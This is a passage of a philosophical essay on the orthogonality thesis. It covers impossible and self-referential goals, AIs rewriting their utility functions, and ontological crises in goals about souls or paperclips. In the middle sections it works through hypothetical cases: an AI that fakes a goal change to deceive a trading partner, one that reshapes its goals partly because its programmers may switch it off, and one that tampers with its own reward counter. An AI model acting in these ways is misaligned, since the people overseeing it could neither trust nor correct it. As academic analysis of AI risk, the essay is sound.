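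An environment that never gives a reward adds zero to every agent's score, so it doesn't affect how agents compare. The formula doesn't include the agent's own final goal, so an agent whose final goal is impossible could in principle be as intelligent as any other on this measure.

However, the formula measures what an agent does, and an agent may not care about the rewards. Suppose we test the agent that wants only a perpetual motion machine. If it thinks the machine might be possible, we can pay it for good answers, and it will try hard because it needs the money for its laboratory. If it is certain the machine is impossible, no payment can help it reach its goal, so it might get a very low score even though nothing is wrong with its reasoning.

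We could test whether an agent with an impossible goal is intelligent by copying it and giving the copy an achievable goal. If the copy did very well, we should conclude that the original had the same ability but no reason to use it. This fits Bostrom's definition of intelligence as a skill, since people can have skills they never use.

Some philosophers prefer a definition of intelligence that also requires reasonable ends, and they might count impossible ends as unreasonable. Arbital's reply to a similar proposal about paperclips is that if an agent can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy), defining it as unintelligent doesn't make it less powerful. The same is true of an agent that takes a star's energy to look for exceptions to thermodynamics.

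### Wishing for the impossible

Even if a very intelligent agent could have a program that assigns value to an impossible outcome, we might doubt that this counts as a goal. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes wishing from choosing. People can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but anyone who claimed to choose them would seem silly. People can also wish for possible things that their own efforts could never bring about, as when a spectator wishes for a particular athlete to win. People can't choose past events either, so nobody chooses to have sacked Troy.

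Aristotle's account of deliberation explains why choice has this limit. A doctor takes healing as her end and doesn't deliberate about whether to pursue it. She asks what would produce it, then what would produce that, until she reaches something she can do now. If a step turns out to be impossible, for example because she can't get the money it requires, she gives up the search. Otherwise she acts. A choice is the last step in this kind of search, and a correct search for the means to an impossible end never reaches an action.

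A person might pursue an impossible goal if she mistakenly believes she can achieve it. Aristotle limits choice to what a person thinks her own efforts could bring about, so someone who wrongly believes she can square the circle may choose one construction after another.

Aristotle says that wish relates to ends and choice to means. A final goal is an end, so his view seems to allow an intelligent agent to have an impossible one. An agent that knows its goal is impossible can still wish for it but can't choose anything for its sake. This partly agrees with expected utility theory, in which all the agent's policies have equal expected utility. But Aristotle's deliberator gives up, whereas in expected utility theory giving up is no better than any other policy. Aristotle also treats a goal as either possible or impossible, which leaves it unclear what someone should do about a goal they have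 a one in a million chance of achieving.

### Intending and trying

More recent philosophers have asked the same question about intention, which, unlike a wish, commits a person to acting. Michael Bratman thinks of intentions as parts of plans. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a Metapsychology review of his work, quotes his view that intentions face "distinctive rational pressures of consistency and coherence" that ordinary desires don't. For example, a person may want to spend the whole evening at each of two parties, but she can't sensibly plan to do both.

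It doesn't follow that nobody could have such a plan. *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* points out that Bratman's principles give us grounds to criticise a person whose intentions contradict each other or her own beliefs, but don't make it impossible to have such intentions. Bratman also denies that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. A man who knows he is absent-minded can intend to stop at a shop on his way home without believing that he will. But he doesn't believe that he will fail either, so his case is different from that of someone who thinks her goal is impossible.

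In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri describe two stricter views. Robert Audi holds that a person who intends to do something must believe that she probably will. Alfred Mele requires only that she not believe that she probably won't. Both views rule out intending to do something one believes is impossible.

Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, defends the opposite view, which he calls the autonomy thesis. It is the claim that a person can intend to do something even though she believes it to be impossible. Philosophers have supported this claim with examples:

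- Elizabeth Anscombe describes a soldier who is determined not to break down under torture, although he is as certain as he can be that he will.
- Irving Thalberg describes a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer, although she strongly and wrongly believes that he has already drowned.
- Ludwig's own example is a driver who tries to start a car with a dead battery because his car is blocking in an angry neighbour.

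Thalberg counts two kinds of things as impossible. One kind conflicts with the laws of nature as the agent understands them, such as flying by flapping one's hands. The other is beyond the agent's technical means, such as curing a disease that medicine can't yet cure. Such a cure may still be realisable.

The people in these examples differ from the agent with the impossible machine because each either has another reason to act or is not certain of failure. The driver can calm his neighbour by turning the key even if the car doesn't start, and that achievable goal explains what he does. The soldier may do some good by holding out for another hour. The lifeguard has a strong belief, but she may not be completely certain, and a small chance of saving a life is worth a few minutes' effort.

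Fred Adams objects to the autonomy thesis by asking what would make an action an attempt at one impossible thing rather than another. If Ludwig were right, Adams argues, it seems he could try to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing the abstract of his paper. Adams concludes that nobody can try to do what they believe is impossible.

One possible reply is that an attempt is an action that the agent thinks might succeed if success were possible. Turning the key in a car with a dead battery can be an attempt to start it, because it might work if the battery had some charge. Typing isn't an attempt to fly across the Atlantic, because it wouldn't carry anyone across even if people could fly. An agent that is almost certain of failure likewise ranks its policies by how well they would work if the goal were reachable. The reply works for perpetual motion but not for the goal of having a number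 of apples that is both even and odd. If buying apples is no more promising than selling them, neither is a better candidate for an attempt.

Buckwalter and colleagues tested how people without philosophical training use the word "intend". They gave 540 people short stories in which a character said an action was possible or impossible and then promised to do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the character intended to do it was 6.32 when she called the action possible and 5.25 when she called it impossible.

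A second experiment was about a physicist who believes the laws of mathematics make it impossible to solve a certain proof, but says she will solve it. When participants chose between "does intend" and "does not intend", 94% said she intended to solve it. But when they chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", only 46% said she actually did. A third experiment repeated the second pair of options but added that she had cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof, which raised the figure to 82%.

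The results suggest that, under the everyday concept of intention, a person can intend to do something she believes is impossible. The results are weaker evidence about an agent that is certain it will fail. Someone who cancels all her other work for a task probably suspects that it can be done, even if she says it can't, and the participants may have assumed this about her. Buckwalter and colleagues mention that people often find it hard to accept that something in a story is completely impossible. They also say that their results don't show whether such intentions are rational.

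### Goals without desirability

The decision theory that Richard Jeffrey presented in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is stricter about wanting the impossible than Aristotle is. Jeffrey gives both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is roughly how much the agent would welcome the news that it was true. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

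des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a mathematician hopes to prove a conjecture. Finding a short proof has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.03, and finding a long one has a desirability of 4 and a probability of 0.01. The desirability of finding a proof is then (0.3 + 0.04) / 0.04 = 8.5. If both probabilities were a thousand times smaller, it would still be 8.5, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor. A very unlikely goal can therefore be as desirable as a likely one.

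If both probabilities were zero, the formula would give 0/0, which is undefined. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition with a probability of zero has no desirability. A desirability of zero would still give it a place in the agent's ranking. Once the mathematician is certain that no proof exists, she no longer prefers finding one to not finding one.

A utility function can assign a number to an outcome whatever its probability. An agent can give a utility of 1 to the outcome in which someone squares the circle, but if it gives that outcome a probability of zero, the outcome adds nothing to the expected utility of any action. In expected utility theory, then, an agent can value something it is certain is impossible, although this doesn't affect its choices. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can't value such an outcome at all.

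Jeffrey's result seems too strict as an account of what people value. A mathematician may be certain that her conjecture is false and still wish it were true, just as people can wish for immortality, which is Aristotle's example. The result also depends on certainty, not on impossibility. A mathematician who mistakenly gives an impossible proof a one in a billion chance can still have a preference about it. Yet Jeffrey's theory assigns no desirability to a possible event with a probability of zero, such as a dart landing on an exact point.

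On this theory, an agent whose only goal had a probability of zero would rank every other proposition equally, so its choices would be consistent with any beliefs. An observer couldn't work out from its choices what it wanted or even what it thought was true.

### What each view allows

The views differ most about an agent that is certain it will fail, but some of them also restrict what an agent can do when success is merely very unlikely:

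| Attitude towards a goal | If the agent thinks success is possible but very unlikely | If the agent is certain that success is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Wishing for it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choosing means to it | Allowed, if the agent thinks its own efforts could succeed | Ruled out |
| Intending it, on Audi's or Mele's view | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Intending it, on Bratman's view | Allowed | Possible, but open to criticism |
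| Intending it, on the autonomy thesis | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trying to achieve it, on Adams's view | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Finding it desirable, in Jeffrey's theory | Allowed | Undefined |
| Giving it a high utility | Allowed, and can affect choices | Allowed, but never affects choices |

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and valuing something for its own sake is closer to wishing for it or giving it a high utility than to intending it. If we understand goals in this way, a highly intelligent agent can have a goal that it knows is impossible. Someone who thinks that a goal must be able to guide behaviour will deny this, but should accept that an agent can have a goal to which it gives a one in a million chance. Audi and Mele can accept this too. They would say that the agent intends to build a laboratory and look for an exception to thermodynamics, but only hopes to find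 one.

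## Goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or goals

A goal can be easy to achieve but hard to combine with high intelligence. An agent that wants to be an idiot could probably become one, and greater intelligence might help it find a way sooner. Armstrong gives this as one of three examples of goals that his restricted thesis excludes, and Arbital adds a fourth about an agent's reasons for acting. The four goals are hard to combine with high intelligence for different reasons.

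### Wanting to be an idiot

A mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom calls this a dynamical constraint because it limits how the mind can develop, not what it can be like at a given moment. A highly intelligent agent can have this goal, but it will then use its intelligence to make itself stupid. Armstrong adds that it's hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent.

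If the agent had no access to its own program, it might stay intelligent for centuries. It might also have a reason to wait if it wanted to spend as many years as possible as an idiot. Suppose that if it made itself an idiot today, an accident would destroy it in ten years, but if it first spent 50 years building machines to look after it, it would survive as an idiot for a thousand years. It should then stay intelligent for those 50 years and gather resources, like an agent with a more ordinary goal.

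Another of Armstrong's examples is "I want to impress people who want me to be an idiot!" If these people judge the agent by its conversation, it can pretend to be an idiot, and greater intelligence will make the act more convincing. But if they can read its program, pretending won't work and the agent will have to become an idiot.

### Proving a statement that keeps changing

Armstrong's remaining example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any reliable set of mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic and write a statement that amounts to "these rules do not prove this statement". If the rules proved it, they would prove something false, so a reasoner that uses only those rules can never prove its own Gödel statement, even though it is true.

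Suppose that each increase in intelligence gives the agent new rules and lets it keep the old ones. At level 1, it wants to prove the Gödel statement for level 2. The level 2 rules can't prove that statement, so the level 1 rules can't either. If the agent moves up to level 2, its goal now refers to the Gödel statement for level 3, the level it would reach next. An agent with this goal can exist at any level of intelligence, but it can never achieve the goal.

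The goal is impossible because the statement the agent has to prove changes whenever the agent moves to a new level. If the goal were always to prove the Gödel statement for level 2, the agent might succeed at level 3, provided its new rules let it prove that the level 2 rules were reliable. Becoming more intelligent would then be a good plan.

### Having the right reasons

Arbital's example is "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips", where "terminal" means "final". Any way of thinking that produces the right result will satisfy most goals, but this one also requires the agent to have a particular kind of reason.

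Suppose an agent's only final goal is to make paperclips for the sake of some other final goal. It can make paperclips, but it has no other final goal to make them for. It could give itself one, such as a love of the sound of metal falling into a box, and then make paperclips for the sound. It would succeed, but only by acquiring a second final goal. However intelligent it is, an agent can therefore have this goal but can't achieve it while it has no other.

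Some goals about an agent's own goals are much less strange. Bostrom mentions a final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. An agent could achieve this without becoming less intelligent, although its other goals might then matter less to it.

A few self-referring goals are impossible for any agent to have. Armstrong describes an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart the goals of one particular agent. If the anti-agent targeted itself, it would achieve its goal exactly when it failed to achieve it. No utility function can represent this goal, because it would have to assign 1 to exactly the outcomes to which it assigned 0.

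In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses self-referential contradictions as one of four lines of criticism of the orthogonality and convergence theses. He concludes that the criticisms raise doubts about the validity and scope of both theses but are "far from conclusive". He recommends caution about predictions based on the theses rather than abandoning them. *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), an interview with him by Philosophical Disquisitions, treats self-referential goals and incoherent goals as separate problems. They do need separate treatment, because an agent can coherently want to be unintelligent.

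### An agent that rewrites its utility function

An agent's final goal can also come to depend on its intelligence when the goal doesn't mention the agent. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) begin with an AI that wants only paperclips and argue that it may have good reason to change what it wants. Their examples are directed only against strong orthogonality, which has to hold in every environment, and not against weak orthogonality, which has to hold only in some environment. (Arbital uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction, about efficiency.) Miller and colleagues count Bostrom's stupidity-seeking agent as an exception to both, but the weak version seems to hold as long as there is an environment in which the agent can't alter itself.

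An agent has to judge a new utility function by its present one. A paperclip maximiser asks which function would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is usually the one it already has. The construction needs a case in which the answer is different. Such a case may arise when other agents respond to the utility function itself, and not only to behaviour. Suppose an agent has a utility function U, and others would respond to a different function U′ in a way that is better according to U. The agent then has a reason to replace U with U′, because it can't get the same response by keeping U and behaving as if it had U′.

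Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably hold in most cases of this kind:

1. The agent expects the change to produce a better result according to its old utility function.
2. It cares about how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

One example is an AI that promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Suppose Alice has enough steel for 100 paperclips. The AI promises to make her a gate with a fifth of the steel if she hands it all over. An AI that cares only about paperclips will break this promise once it has the steel. Alice realises this, so she keeps the steel, and the AI can make only 10 paperclips.

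The AI could change its utility function so that it would hate to break a promise, and let Alice inspect the result. It could also merely pretend to change:

| What the AI does | What Alice does | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a promise but keeps its utility function | Keeps the steel | 10 |
| Really changes its utility function | Hands over the steel and gets a gate | 80 |
| Pretends to change, and Alice believes it | Hands over the steel and gets nothing | 100 |
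| Pretends to change, and Alice catches it | Keeps the steel | 10 |

If Alice catches a pretence with probability q, pretending produces an average of 100 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 100 − 90q paperclips. This is more than 80 only if q is below about 0.22. An AI that Alice would catch half the time should therefore really change its goal, while a more intelligent one that she would catch one time in ten should pretend and keep wanting only paperclips. The two AIs started with the same goal in the same environment, but their different levels of intelligence led them to different final goals. This violates strong orthogonality. It doesn't violate the weak version, because an AI far more powerful than everyone around it needn't care what Alice thinks and can keep its goal.

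Miller and colleagues tell a story in which an AI makes several such changes. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence realises that its programmers may switch it off, so it gives their wishes half the weight in its utility function. Later it reduces the weight on paperclips to a third to include the rest of humanity. It also rewrites its code to make its goals easier to read, and adds a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

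Some changes an AI could make to its own goals would not make it nicer. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that has made itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both have changed themselves in this way, neither gets anything. An AI that wanted more paperclips and expected to meet enemies could make itself detest green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

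An AI wouldn't necessarily make itself completely honest either. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if he isn't sure. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that a strong castle is strong, so its silence would reveal a weak one, and it will lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows that it can lie, its announcements reveal nothing and the attacker always raids the fields. If losing the castle counts as a loss of 100 and a raid as a loss of 20, the AI loses an average of 50 if it can't lie and 20 if it can, so it is better off being able to lie.

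A series of changes to an agent's goals can also defeat its original goal, even if the agent agrees to each change. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies, and each decides to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new utility functions, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace may be worth more than all the paperclips they would lose. If they agree, the original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that its original utility function would reject, but allies may trust it less if its old goal still controls which changes it can accept.

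Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paperclip maximiser that replaces its goal in a single change. A more powerful AI, which can read the maximiser's source code, orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip the other AI comes across. If it obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser obeys because that results in more paperclips. Häggström thinks the example works on the two classical theories of rational decision, but apparently not on functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach intended partly to protect agents from this kind of blackmail.

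### Competition between many agents

Miller and colleagues' most extreme case is an environment in which many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive. All have the same technology, they don't coordinate to limit the competition, and a slight disadvantage is fatal. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, for example by caring about keeping promises to its allies. The rest, 1 − p, is for its other goals. If a larger p brings in more resources, an AI with a p of 0.50 will lose to one with 0.51, which will lose to one with 0.52, and so on. The survivors will have almost abandoned their original goals, and they may all have nearly the same utility function.

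Miller and colleagues stress that this convergence is only a possibility. The AIs might agree on an upper limit for p, although each would be tempted to cheat. The best utility function for one AI might also depend on the utility functions of the others. For example, if aggressive agents do well among passive ones but ruin each other in fights, a mixture of the two can last. A former paperclip maximiser would also probably keep some interest in paperclips, because it would have had reason to build in a rule against changes that reduced the expected number of paperclips.

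### How much these cases exclude

Armstrong's exception would be very large if it covered every goal whose pursuit requires an agent to think about itself. The forum post *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* argues for something close to this. A powerful AI that wants to change the physical world is an important part of that world, so its model of the world must include itself. The post claims that the AI must also value keeping this model accurate, because it might otherwise corrupt the model instead of changing the world. It concludes that any such AI is an exception to the thesis.

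Commenters reply that having an accurate model can be an instrumental goal. A paperclip maximiser needs to know where it is, how much steel it has and what its own machines can do, but only because this knowledge helps it make paperclips. The knowledge isn't part of its final goal.

Final goals that mention the agent are also common, and most cause no trouble. A person may want to be happy or to win at chess herself. Arbital points out that AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a very capable agent, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. A commenter on the forum post imagines an AI that wants the highest possible count from its own paperclip-counting machinery. A weak version might make paperclips, while a stronger one might tamper with the counter. The tampering would be an unwelcome surprise to designers who wanted paperclips, but both versions have the same goal,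 and the stronger one achieves it better.

A goal conflicts with high intelligence when achieving it requires the agent to be less intelligent. Such goals seem rare and marginal. People often want to sleep or get drunk, but usually for a limited time and for the sake of something else. Designers would rarely have reason to build an agent whose final goal was to be stupid. Armstrong's restriction also excludes some goals that are compatible with high intelligence, such as being as intelligent as possible.

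The cases in Miller and colleagues' paper are harder to dismiss as marginal, because they can involve almost any goal. Armstrong's restriction doesn't exclude the paperclip maximiser. But neither Armstrong nor Bostrom was defending strong orthogonality. Armstrong's thesis is only that highly intelligent agents with a given goal can exist, and he says he won't try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible "in principle", and the same paper lists signalling to others and satisfying their preferences among the reasons an agent might change its final goals.

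Miller and colleagues seem to have recognised this. The January 2020 draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, already said that its examples did not affect the weak version, but only the published paper has "strong" in its title. The published abstract adds that nothing in the analysis weakens arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

Miller and colleagues' examples do cast doubt on the assumption that an agent will keep the goal it started with. They believe that an AI would benefit from changing its utility function in "a vast number of situations". A year later, Häggström wrote that superintelligent agents would rarely or never change their final goals except in special game-theoretic situations. The two statements are compatible if such situations are numerous but unusual. How often an AI would meet them depends on whether it has rivals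 strong enough to worry about and whether those rivals can tell what it wants.

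## Goals whose terms turn out to refer to nothing

Even an agent with no rivals may discover, as it learns more about the world, that its designers stated its final goal in words that don't refer to anything. Tegmark, a physicist, argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that this could happen to any goal that people state in terms of their present understanding. He was questioning the claim, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, that an agent will keep its goals as it becomes more capable.

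### From better models to undefined goals

Tegmark's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that wants to achieve its goal has a reason to improve its model of the world.
2. A better model can show that the goal's terms refer to nothing.
3. A goal whose terms refer to nothing is undefined.
4. Therefore, any goal that people state in today's terms may turn out to be undefined.

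Tegmark imagines an AI designed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first tries to make people more compassionate and get more of them into church. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that souls do not exist. Tegmark asks "Now what?" and leaves the question open. He suggests that the goal of maximising the meaningfulness of human life might fail in the same way.

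Bostrom and Omohundro would agree that agents have a reason to improve their models. The AI may not care whether souls exist, just as the agent that wanted only a perpetual motion machine had no use for a test of whether one was possible. But the AI needs to understand human minds to influence them, and it may find out about souls in the process.

A better model can show that some terms refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. An agent that wanted as much phlogiston as possible would have had the same problem as Tegmark's AI. More often, though, a discovery explains a thing without showing that it never existed. When people learned that metal consists of atoms, they learned something about paperclips but did not conclude that paperclips don't exist.

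The difference is how much theory is built into a word's meaning. A soul is supposed to be something that survives the body's death, so a theory of the mind can contradict the belief that people have souls. A paperclip is a bent piece of wire that holds paper together, so anyone could refute a theory that implied there were no paperclips by finding one in a desk drawer.

The conclusion is only that a future discovery "may" show any given goal to be undefined, much as any given bridge may collapse. It doesn't follow that most goals are likely to turn out to be undefined, or that all goals are equally at risk.

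### A score of zero and no score at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on the essay by email, and Tegmark (2014) posted the comments online. Yudkowsky says that an agent compares its actions by their expected utilities, so its utility function must assign numbers to the agent's models of reality, and there must be a feasible way to estimate the averages of those numbers. He thinks these requirements exclude the vast majority of "completely chaotic" functions, but not one that favours making lots of paperclips.

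An ontological crisis, a term Yudkowsky takes from Peter de Blanc, occurs when the model that best fits the evidence is one that the utility function can't run on, or one in which it detects nothing of value. These are different problems. A small change to the goal about souls is enough to turn one into the other:

| The agent's goal | Its score if there are no souls |
|---|---|
| As many souls in heaven as possible | 0, whatever the agent does |
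| As few souls in hell as possible | 0, the best possible score, whatever the agent does |
| As large a proportion of souls in heaven as possible | 0 divided by 0, which is undefined |
| As many souls in heaven and apples in the orchard as possible | The number of apples |

Tegmark's AI counts souls, so its score is zero, which is a well-defined number. Yudkowsky imagines a program that examines the description of a universe and detects every soul in it. The program would work perfectly and still detect none in the universes that best explain the agent's observations. The agent's utility function doesn't change when it discovers that there are no souls. Yudkowsky says that we can't tell what the agent will do without knowing more about its design, but that it might well base most of its actions on unlikely scenarios in which hidden souls exist and it can affect them. The agent that wanted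 a perpetual motion machine similarly planned for unlikely exceptions to thermodynamics.

A goal like this has a definite meaning even though it is impossible to achieve, so the premise that empty terms make a goal undefined is false in this case. The AI had to know what would count as a soul to discover that there were none. An agent that wanted as few souls in hell as possible would learn from the same discovery that its goal was already completely fulfilled.

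The goal about proportions has a more serious problem. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.999 that souls exist, and it has a policy that would get 80% of them into heaven if they do. The policy's expected utility is

0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × (0/0),

which isn't a number. If the utility of one possible world is undefined, so is the whole sum, however improbable that world is. The agent therefore can't rank its policies even while it is almost sure that souls exist. Its goal doesn't become undefined when it learns more about consciousness. It was already unusable when the designers wrote it, unless the agent started out certain that there were souls.

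The designers could add a default score for worlds without souls. If nothing the agent does can affect whether there are souls, any fixed default will produce the same ranking of policies. The choice of default matters when the agent can affect whether the things its goal refers to exist. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the proportion of pandas that are healthy. If a world without pandas scores 1, the agent can get a perfect score by killing them all. If such a world scores 0, the agent has a reason to keep at least one healthy panda alive.

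A utility function can also return zero when the things it is meant to count exist. Suppose a program counts the objects labelled "paperclip" in an agent's model of the world, and the agent replaces that model with a more accurate one that lists only atoms and their positions. The program will no longer find anything with that label, so the agent will behave as if it had discovered that there were no paperclips, even though they all still exist. Yudkowsky expects designers to need a method for reconnecting a goal to the agent's new descriptions of things. He thinks people already do something like this, since we discovered that brains consist of neurons and still know what it means to be happy. But if a goal refers to souls and there are no souls, such a method may have nothing to reconnect the goal to.

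### Goals that are beyond repair

Tegmark replied that not every crisis has a solution, though he accepted that one of de Blanc's simple examples arguably has a clear best one. He doubted that any behaviour would count as a "solution" if a discovery overturned the agent's entire worldview and showed its goal to be "undefined beyond repair". He had meant the example of the souls to illustrate such a case.

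An example from physics illustrates his point better. Suppose that, before Einstein, someone had designed an agent to make lamps on distant planets flash at exactly the same moment. According to relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same moment depends on how the observer is moving, so two observers can disagree about whether the agent has succeeded without either being wrong. The goal as stated depends on the whole universe sharing a single present moment. Because it doesn't, no score for that goal is correct, including zero.

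Even this goal may be repairable. The designers could specify an observer, such as one at rest relative to the Sun, but many other observers would do equally well, and the original goal gives no reason to prefer one of them. A commenter on the exchange expected most crises to be like this. The agent would have several reasonable ways to interpret its old goal, and nothing would force it to choose a particular one. The commenter thought the original utility function would then not strictly be a utility function, because it wouldn't determine which actions were better until someone chose an interpretation.

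Tegmark's other example, the meaningfulness of human life, seems to be of this kind. One person may find meaning in raising children and another in prayer or scientific discovery. The designers could have noticed this ambiguity before they switched the AI on, because seeing it doesn't require a better model of the world.

### Goals stated in the language of physics

Tegmark has a second objection to the idea of a final goal for a very powerful AI. Goals such as winning a game of chess or driving legally to a destination are clear because they apply to a known context for a limited time. An agent that shapes the entire future of life in the universe has no such limits, so he thinks a well-defined goal for it would have to specify the arrangement of every particle at the end of time, if time has an end.

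The designers would also have to decide which of more than a googolplex of arrangements was best (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The vast majority contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience gives us little idea how good they would be. Tegmark adds that words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" arose through human evolution, and there is no guarantee that a superintelligent AI could define them rigorously.

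His standard is stricter than decision theory requires. A utility function doesn't have to pick out a single arrangement of particles or refer to the end of time. For example, it could count the paperclips on Earth at noon, London time, on 1 January 2100. An immense number of arrangements would get the same score, and the designers wouldn't have to consider each one, because a short rule covers them all.

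An endless future does cause difficulties for goals that add up value over all of it. Suppose one policy would keep 100 paperclips in existence forever and another would keep 200. If the agent counts one point per paperclip per year, both totals are infinite, so it can't use them to prefer the second policy. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, the totals are 100/0.01 = 10,000 and 200/0.01 = 20,000. The agent can then rank the policies, but it also cares less about paperclips in the distant future, which its designers may not have wanted.

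Tegmark thinks that, of the goals people can program today, only those in purely physical terms are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. He lists several quantities that seem likely to have rigorous definitions in terms of particles:

- the fraction of the universe's matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria
- "causal entropy", which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed and which roughly measures how many future opportunities remain open
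- the AI's ability to predict the future
- the computational capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which Giulio Tononi identifies with a quantity called integrated information.

An AI could also maximise ordinary entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. But closed systems tend towards maximum entropy anyway, and without gravity the result is a uniform state in which nothing changes. An AI that maximised consciousness might prefer 10 billion people in unbearable suffering to 9 billion happy ones. Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. Human beings don't seem to be the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve that goal better by eliminating us.

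Yudkowsky's comments cast doubt on the guarantee. Nobody knows the final laws of physics. If designers stated a goal in terms of the exact physical states described by the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, even a slight error in the theory would cause an ontological crisis. Scientific terms may be more vulnerable to this than everyday ones. Chemists once accepted phlogiston, which turned out not to exist, but someone who wanted paperclips in 1900 would still have known what to count after physicists discovered quantum mechanics.

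Tegmark's list also includes the fraction of matter in human form, but "human" isn't a concept from physics. The laws of physics don't determine whether water that someone has just drunk is part of her body yet. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) presents an argument, without judging its conclusion, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. One step in the argument is that concepts such as "happiness", "humans" and "being alive" are hard to ground in fundamental physics, and therefore hard to capture formally. If that is right, the fraction of matter in human form isn't obviously a well-defined quantity. If Tegmark can define a human being in terms of particles, he can presumably define a paperclip too, and then many everyday goals are as well defined as the ones on his list.

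A term that is hard to define can still refer to something. Human beings exist, even though nobody can write down a formula that picks them out. Designers who tried might write the wrong formula, and their AI would then have a well-defined goal that wasn't the one they intended.

### How much of the challenge survives

In a footnote to *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) recommended Tegmark's paper as a "very interesting critique" of goal-content integrity. He thought goal-content integrity and the orthogonality thesis were both plausible but unproven, and that both might be false. In 2019, he included what he called Tegmark's physics challenge among the four criticisms he found inconclusive, though he thought the theory needed more rigorous foundations.

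Tegmark also wrote that greater understanding might show an agent's old goals to be "misguided", which is a different fault from referring to nothing. Häggström later responded to a similar idea from the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

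On this view, an agent can't find its own final goal misguided, because it has no deeper standard to judge that goal by. It can still discover that the goal refers to nothing, since that is a question about the world, but the discovery gives it no basis for choosing another. If the AI in Tegmark's example took up some other cause after learning that there were no souls, Häggström's reasoning suggests that it must have cared about something else all along.

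Tegmark (2017) repeats the argument in *Friendly AI*, an extract from his book *Life 3.0*, with the example of the souls almost unchanged. He concludes that we don't yet know how to build a self-improving AI that is guaranteed to retain human-friendly goals, or even whether it is possible. This conclusion doesn't depend on the premise that empty goals are undefined. An AI that devoted itself to the slim chance that hidden souls exist would have kept the utility function its designers gave it, but the result might still appall them.

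### Hume on passions and false suppositions

David Hume discussed a similar problem about human desires in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he argued against the idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that reason should win. Mattey, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces this idea back at least as far as Plato. According to Hume, a passion can be contrary to reason only if some judgement accompanies it. Either the passion rests on a false belief that something exists, or the person chooses means insufficient for her end. Hume holds that the passion yields once the person sees the mistake.

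His principle clearly applies to derived goals. Tegmark's AI wants more people to go to church only because it thinks this will get more souls into heaven. If it became certain that there were no souls, it would have no reason to want full churches.

It is harder to say whether the principle applies to final goals. Hume treats mistakes about means separately, so his remark about things that don't exist presumably covers more than instrumental desires. His examples include hope, fear, grief and joy, which people often feel about things that matter to them for their own sake. A widow may hope for its own sake that her husband's soul is at peace, but she could no longer hope this if she became certain that he had no soul.

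She might still think it would have been better if he had had a soul and it were at peace. Unlike her hope, this preference doesn't depend on a belief about what exists. A utility function is more like the preference. It can assign a high number to worlds in which souls reach heaven without including the claim that we live in such a world, so it contains no false supposition for the agent to correct.

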